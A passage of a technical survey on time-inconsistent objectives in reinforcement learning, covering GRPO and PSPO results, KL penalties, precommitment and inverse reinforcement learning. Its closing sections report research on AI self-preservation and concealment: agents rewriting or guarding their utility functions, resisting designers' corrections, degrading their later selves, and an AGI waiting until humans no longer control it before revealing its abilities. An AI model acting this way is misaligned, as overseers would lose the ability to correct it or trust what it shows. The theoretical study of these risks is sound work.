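In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 steps to examine what GRPO improves. On MATH-500, the single-attempt success rate rose from 38.8% to 51.4%. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes answers less random, it rose only from 51.5% to 55.7%. At that temperature, pass@16 stayed at 83.6%, and majority voting over 16 answers fell slightly, from 68.0% to 66.8%. On harder problems from the AMC competition, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%. Most of the gain came from concentrating probability on answers that were already most common.

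Fan traces this to problems that look alike to the model. Suppose the correct answer is A for 70% of the problems in such a group and B for the rest. At the best mix of answers, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the share of problems an answer solves, multiplied by f′ of its probability, must be the same for every answer in the mix.

With the logarithm, f′(p) = 1/p, so the best policy answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It succeeds on 58% of single attempts and almost always succeeds within 16 attempts. Under REINFORCE and GRPO, the best policy always answers A, which succeeds 70% of the time however many attempts the model makes. Under pass@8, the best policy splits its answers almost evenly, 53% to 47%. Fan proves that, with three or more possible answers, the logarithm is the only function of p whose best policy always matches the true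 proportions.

MaxRL matches the frequencies of the correct answers only with enough samples. If those frequencies are 65%, 20%, 8%, 5% and 2%, the best policy for MaxRL with eight samples gives each of the three least common answers a probability below 0.04%.

Fan proposes a different objective, which depends on the whole distribution of answers. If q(a) is the probability of answer a, the success rate splits into

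p = ½B + ½ Σ q(a)²,

where B is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well a set of probabilities predicts an outcome. The last term is half the probability that two sampled answers agree. It rises when the model concentrates on one answer, even a wrong one.

Fan's method, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO), removes this term for most of training. It lowers each answer's reward by the share of the other samples that gave the same answer. In the example, the average reward is 0.7 − q(A) for answering A and 0.3 − q(B) for answering B, and these are equal when the probabilities match the true proportions. Near the end of training, PSPO gradually restores the term to improve performance on single attempts.

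Fan tested PSPO in simulations with five possible answers per problem and eight samples per prompt. In one simulation, nothing distinguished the problems within a group. In another, the problems had distinguishing features, but the model learned them more slowly than it learned to favour common answers.

| Training | No features, pass@1 | No features, pass@16 | Slow features, pass@1 | Slow features, pass@16 |
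|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 64.5% | 76.9% | 86.6% |
| MaxRL | 60.5% | 71.8% | 75.9% | 96.1% |
| PSPO without its final stage | 46.6% | 90.3% | 72.3% | 97.8% |
| Full PSPO | 62.3% | 70.8% | 75.4% | 95.8% |

With slow features, GRPO nearly eliminated some correct minority answers before the model could learn when to give them. PSPO without its final stage kept those answers available but did somewhat worse on single attempts. In the same setting, the full method was slightly behind MaxRL on both measures. The simulations also assume that favouring common answers is faster than learning new features. Fan has yet to report tests of PSPO on a language model, which would show how often that assumption holds.

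### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. The objective becomes E[R] − β · KL. Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the trained model's answers of

log (probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model).

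This penalty is nonlinear in the policy, because the trained model's probabilities appear both inside the logarithm and as the weights in the average, but it causes no time inconsistency. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens (Zhang, 2026, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*). The penalty is therefore an expected sum of per-token costs. Each cost depends only on the model's choice at that point, and a branch that occurs half the time contributes half its later costs. Variance lacks this property because it also depends on how much the average returns of the branches differ.

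The recursion in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) starts from the reward of a complete answer and works backward. For a partial answer s, with π₀ as the reference model,

V(s) = max { Σ π(a) V(s, a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a | s)) },

where the maximum runs over probability distributions π for the next token a. The solution multiplies each reference probability by exp((V(s, a) − V(s))/β), and the value is

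V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(V(s, a)/β).

This is the exponential utility from earlier, with λ = 1/β, applied to the rewards the reference model would earn.

For example, suppose the reference model's first token is equally likely to be good or bad. The model succeeds 20% of the time after a good token and never after a bad one. With β = 0.5, the recursion raises the probability of a good first token to 69% and the success rate after it to 65%, so the model succeeds 45% of the time overall. Reweighting complete answers in a single step gives the same 45%.

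The token values have to include future improvements and penalties. Zhang points out that updating each token with the old policy's ordinary values generally gives a different result. In the example, the first token's values would be 0.2 and 0, and the overall success rate would reach only 39%.

Combining this penalty with a nonlinear f brings the conflict back, even for a single prompt. Suppose a tool gives a useful reply half the time. After a useful reply the reference model succeeds 20% of the time, and otherwise success is impossible. The objective is log p minus the penalty, with β = 1. The best plan at the start is to raise the success rate after a useful reply to 77%, but optimizing the same objective afresh once that reply has arrived gives 58%. The results differ because useful replies come only half the time, so at the start the penalty for drifting after one is halved, while a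 given percentage increase in success raises log p by the same amount in both cases.

Standard training follows the plan that is best from the start, because it calculates one weight from complete answers to a prompt and applies it to every token. Some developers avoid the conflict by dropping the penalty. The MaxRL experiments on language models omitted it, and *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) includes the penalty in GRPO's objective but sets its strength to zero.

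## What each solution means for predictable and stable behaviour

An agent can be predictable in one sense and not in another. For each of the four responses to time inconsistency, the table shows whether an observer can forecast the agent's next action from its objective and the current state, whether the agent follows its own plan, whether it changes course if someone lets it replan or retrains it partway through a run, and whether training settles on one policy.

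| Response | Do the objective and current state determine the action? | Does the agent follow its own plan? | Does replanning or retraining midway change its course? | Does training settle on one policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the plan at the start | Not always; the past or the starting point can matter | Yes | Yes | Often, but perhaps at a local optimum |
| Plan afresh at every step | Yes, apart from ties | No | No, because it already replans | Depends on what the planner has to learn |
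| Seek an equilibrium | Yes, if there is only one | Yes | Not if the planner foresees later choices | Usually, if the task has a last step |
| Change the objective | Yes, given any running total it uses | Yes | Not if its parameters stay fixed | As reliably as with an ordinary reward |

### Forecasting the next action

On heads, the precommitted agent takes 4 because the run began with a coin toss. If the same agent started on heads, its best plan would be to take 8. An observer who knows only the objective and the current state cannot tell these cases apart.

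When the conflict comes from discounting, when the agent reaches a state can matter in the same way. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that in tasks of bounded length, naive and equilibrium policies can always depend on the current state alone, but a precommitted policy sometimes can't. In their example, an agent divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it receives the reward, a form of hyperbolic discounting. In one state, it can take a reward of 2 immediately or a reward of 3 one step later. If the agent starts in that state, it values these at 2 and 1.5, so it takes the 2. If it starts two steps earlier, it values them at 0.67 and 0.75, so it plans to wait for the 3.

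A naive agent's next action is easier to forecast, because an observer can solve the problem from the current state and read off the first step. To forecast later actions, the observer has to ignore the agent's plan and solve the problem again at each later state. If a naive agent reported its plan at the start of the coin game, it would report "enter and take 4", and a forecast based on that report would be wrong.

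To predict what an equilibrium agent will do, an observer has to work out what all its later selves will do. Ties between actions can produce several equilibria, in which case the objective and the state don't determine the action. Skalse and Abate get a single policy by assuming that the agent chooses among tied actions with equal probability, but a real agent may break ties differently.

### Goals with different discount rates

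Replacing the objective can sometimes make the current state sufficient for choosing actions, as with the exponential utility. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that this fails for an agent that serves several goals or people with different discount rates. In its example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent adds the two discounted totals. Playing once and then working forever scores 3.20, always working scores 3.00, and always playing scores 1.00. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. But it will face the same choice tomorrow, so a naive agent always plays.

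The objective here is a plain sum, so the conflict comes only from the discount rates. Pitis proves that no other way of combining the goals avoids it under these conditions:

- The combined objective ranks options by expected utility.
- It never reverses an earlier plan.
- It is indifferent whenever every goal is.
- Every goal has some influence, and the method works for any set of goals.

The first and third conditions imply that the combined objective is a weighted sum of the goals with fixed weights, by a theorem of John Harsanyi. If two options are equally good for the first goal, only the second goal distinguishes them, so the combined objective must discount the future at the second goal's rate. By the same argument, it must also discount at the first goal's rate, which is impossible if the rates differ.

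The solution is to make the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. Tomorrow, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever then scores 2.70, and playing once more before working forever scores 2.68, so the agent works as planned. The agent needs to remember only one number per goal, but an observer who doesn't know those numbers can't tell whether it will work or play next.

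With this memory, the first self's preferences determine every later choice, even if the agent's preferences change. Pitis considers this a drawback and proposes letting the old weights fade. In one example, the agent gradually comes to prefer playing only once every ten steps. Under full commitment, the first self gets 3.20 and the agent never plays again after the first step. If the agent keeps 90% of the old weights at each step, the first self still gets 3.105, and after 14 steps of work, later selves start playing once every ten steps. With no memory, the first self gets 2.635.

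### Inferring the objective from behaviour

Observers often want to do the reverse and infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. In the coin example, suppose they know that the agent trades mean against variance but not the weight c it puts on variance. What they can infer about c depends on the type of agent.

| Behaviour | If precommitted | If naive | If equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | c above 3/8 | c above 3/8 | c above 7/32 |
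| Enters and takes 4 | c between 1/6 and 3/8 | Never happens | Never happens |
| Enters and takes 8 | c below 1/6 | c below 3/8 | c below 7/32 |

Only a precommitted agent takes 4, but both equilibrium and precommitted agents can leave. An equilibrium agent with c = 0.25 leaves because it expects its later self to take 8, while a precommitted agent with c = 0.4 leaves because it finds even the best plan too risky. An observer who mistakes the equilibrium agent for the precommitted one will overestimate how much it dislikes variance.

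Inverse reinforcement learning automates this kind of inference, and most of its methods assume exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate study what it could learn about the reward function, with unlimited data, from agents that discount in other ways. Their agents choose at random but favour better actions, so an observer can infer from their behaviour how much better one action is than another. For both naive and equilibrium agents, they prove that two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when both functions give the same differences in value between actions in every state. They leave open the exact condition for precommitted agents, because those agents' choices can depend on the time.

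These differences don't always determine what the agent should do under another discount rate. Suppose an agent gives the next step a weight of 0.5 and can take one reward now or another one step later. Acting now is better by 1 whether the rewards are 2 now and 2 later or 6 now and 10 later, so the agent behaves identically in both cases. But someone who gives the next step a weight of 0.9 would want it to act now in the first case, where the values are 2 and 1.8, and wait in the second, where they are 6 and 9.

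Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every task of bounded length whenever the two ways of discounting give the next step different relative weights. Their theorem also covers two exponential discounters with different rates, so the mismatch in discounting causes the ambiguity, whether or not the agent is time-inconsistent. Each proof concerns behaviour in a single environment. Skalse and Abate note that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reduced the ambiguity for exponential discounters by combining several environments.

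### When someone restarts the planning

If an operator retrains a precommitted agent on the same formula, starting from heads, the agent switches from 4 to 8. For c between 1/6 and 3/8, the switch lowers the score measured from the start by 12c − 2, which is close to zero just above 1/6 and reaches 1 at c = 1/4. Similarly, Lattimore and Hutter prove that under discounting, revising plans loses little if successive selves use nearly consistent discount weights, so rounding errors cannot do serious damage. But a small loss can come with a large change in behaviour, since the agent in the coin example switches from 4 to 8 even when c is just above 1/6.

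An agent will keep following an equilibrium policy when it reconsiders its actions at later steps, but only if its planner still predicts its later choices correctly. If an operator replaces that planner with an ordinary one, which assumes that the agent will carry out whatever plan it finds, the agent will enter and take 8, as the naive agent does.

With the exponential utility from the earlier example, the agent chooses 8 whether it plans before or after the toss, so replanning changes nothing. But the original mean-variance objective gives this plan a score of 0, the lowest of the three, so the agent's stability is not evidence that it does what the designer wanted. The objective with a fixed target of 2 preserves the mean-variance plan, but only if the target stays at 2 through any retraining. If someone recalculates the target after heads, it becomes 8 and the agent takes 8.

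Whether training settles on one policy depends largely on the algorithm. With either temporary rewards or policy iteration, it can keep switching between policies. An agent that plans as it acts doesn't need a trained policy, though it may still have to learn the model it plans with.

### What commitment is worth

An agent that foresees its later choice has a reason to bind itself in advance. In the coin example, its score at the start is 1 if it can commit to taking 4 and 0.5 if it can't, so it would give up as much as 0.5 of its return to be able to commit. Giving up a fixed amount lowers the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged, so the score falls by the same amount. After heads, the agent would give up as much as 4 to get out of the commitment, because it could then take 8 instead of 4.

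A naive agent would give up nothing at the start to commit itself, because it expects to take 4 anyway. But it would gain more from commitment than the agent with foresight, since its score, measured from the start, would rise from 0 to 1.

A commitment is worth less if the later self can break it for a small fee, because this fee works like the one on taking 8 discussed earlier. If the fee is 1, the later self breaks the commitment and keeps 7. Entering then scores 3.5 − 49/16, or about 0.44, so the agent does better to leave and the commitment is worthless. The commitment has its full value of 0.5 only when the fee is at least 4, which is eight times the most the agent would have given up for the commitment at the start.

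### Agents that can alter themselves

An agent that can rewrite its own objective can commit to a plan without an outside device. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above human level. In its example, an agent with the hyperbolic discounting described above can receive 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so the agent wants to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. But on Monday the agent could change its utility function so that it keeps measuring delays from Monday. On Tuesday the values are then still 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

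In the coin example, the corresponding change is to give the later self the objective with the fixed target of 2. A later self bound by an outside commitment would give up as much as 4 to escape it. With the changed objective, the later self prefers 4 and would refuse to be released even if it had to give up nothing. Changing the objective is therefore a more stable form of commitment than blocking an action.

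Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might not make such a change, at least at first. Its creators may have blocked changes to its utility function, or it may value its current preferences for their own sake. It might bind its later self in other ways, such as by making that self less intelligent or corrupting the information it receives. It might also wait until humans no longer control it, to avoid revealing what it can do. Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to choose time-consistent preferences if they can.

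They also argue that a utility function that emerges unpredictably from an AGI's code would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But even if most possible functions are inconsistent, that doesn't show which ones training tends to produce.

A well-known argument holds that agents will try to keep their goals unchanged, because a later self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a version of this for agents that maximise exponentially discounted sums. If the agent foresees how a change will affect its later choices and judges the results by its present utility function, it makes only changes that keep its behaviour optimal by that function. If it judges the results by whatever utility function it will have at the time,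 it does best to adopt one that gives every outcome the maximum value. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had also concluded that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function or its discounting.

With exponentially discounted sums, an agent never gains by changing itself. But in the coin example, judging by its present objective, an agent with the same foresight would accept a loss of up to 0.5 to change the objective its later self uses, because its later self would otherwise abandon the original plan.

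A stable objective also has a drawback for operators. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that protects its utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in it. Whether a time-inconsistent agent resists correction may depend on when it happens. In the coin example, the agent would at the start welcome retraining that made its later self take 4, but once the coin had landed heads it would have a reason to resist that retraining.

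A series of changes to an agent's utility function can also go wrong even when each one looks good at the time. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AGI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt a utility function that weights the two goals equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their new utility function, the extra thumbtacks can outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the first AGI ends up working against its original goal. It could have prevented this by adding to the first change a strong aversion to any later change that its original utility function would score as a loss.

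### Selves that distrust each other

Even selves with the same preferences can settle on a bad pattern. The post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a person who stays up late because he doesn't believe he would work hard after an early night. In the post's formal model, each self picks the best action given correct beliefs about what later selves will do, but the resulting sequence of actions can still be poor.

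For example, suppose every self chooses a reward of 0, 1 or 2, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each self takes 1 if all earlier selves did, and 0 otherwise. A self that takes 1 expects a discounted total of 10, while one that takes 2 expects a total of 2 because all later selves then take 0. So they all take 1, although the total would be 20 if they all took 2.

The equilibrium condition used in the earlier sections rules this out, because it also applies after a departure, when a self would gain by taking 2 instead of 0. But a learner that estimates its later behaviour only from situations it has reached may never check what would happen after a departure. In the coin example, an agent that wrongly expects to take 8 on heads will leave, so it will never see heads or discover the mistake.

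The post suggests that a shared identity could help selves trust each other, much as a recovering alcoholic stays sober because sobriety has become part of who she is. This is a conjecture, and the post doesn't show that trained systems have such an identity. The post also questions whether it is always right to rule out threats that a later self would not want to carry out, since people sometimes punish others at a cost to themselves.

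### Whether a network represents its objective

One objection to the discussion of incentives is that a trained network may not evaluate its options by its training objective. Training selects weights that score well on the objective, but those weights need not represent it. For example, the post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* proposes viewing language models as minimising prediction error, whatever reward later training uses.

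If the objection is right, a fixed network trained to take 4 on heads has no later self that would give up reward to escape. If someone offers it a release that never came up in training, we can't tell from the training objective alone whether it will accept. If the offer did come up in training, whether it accepts depends on the training method. Suppose release reduces the reward by 1, leaving 7 on heads. Gradient ascent on the score from the start trains the network to refuse, because accepting lowers that score from 1 to about 0.44. Using a critic that scores actions from heads trains it to accept, because 7 is more than 4.

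The objection doesn't affect retraining. If an operator resumes training from heads and applies the same formula there, the updates will favour 8 whatever the network represents, because the training procedure calculates the score. The same is true of a system that uses an explicit objective to search for plans before each action.

To have an incentive to bind or rewrite itself, an agent must also evaluate its own later choices. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, ordinary Q-learning doesn't count as self-modification, because the learner follows one fixed rule even when its action in a given state changes. Their results are theorems about ideal agents, and Miller and Yampolskiy's argument is also theoretical. Neither paper tests whether trained networks try to bind or rewrite themselves.
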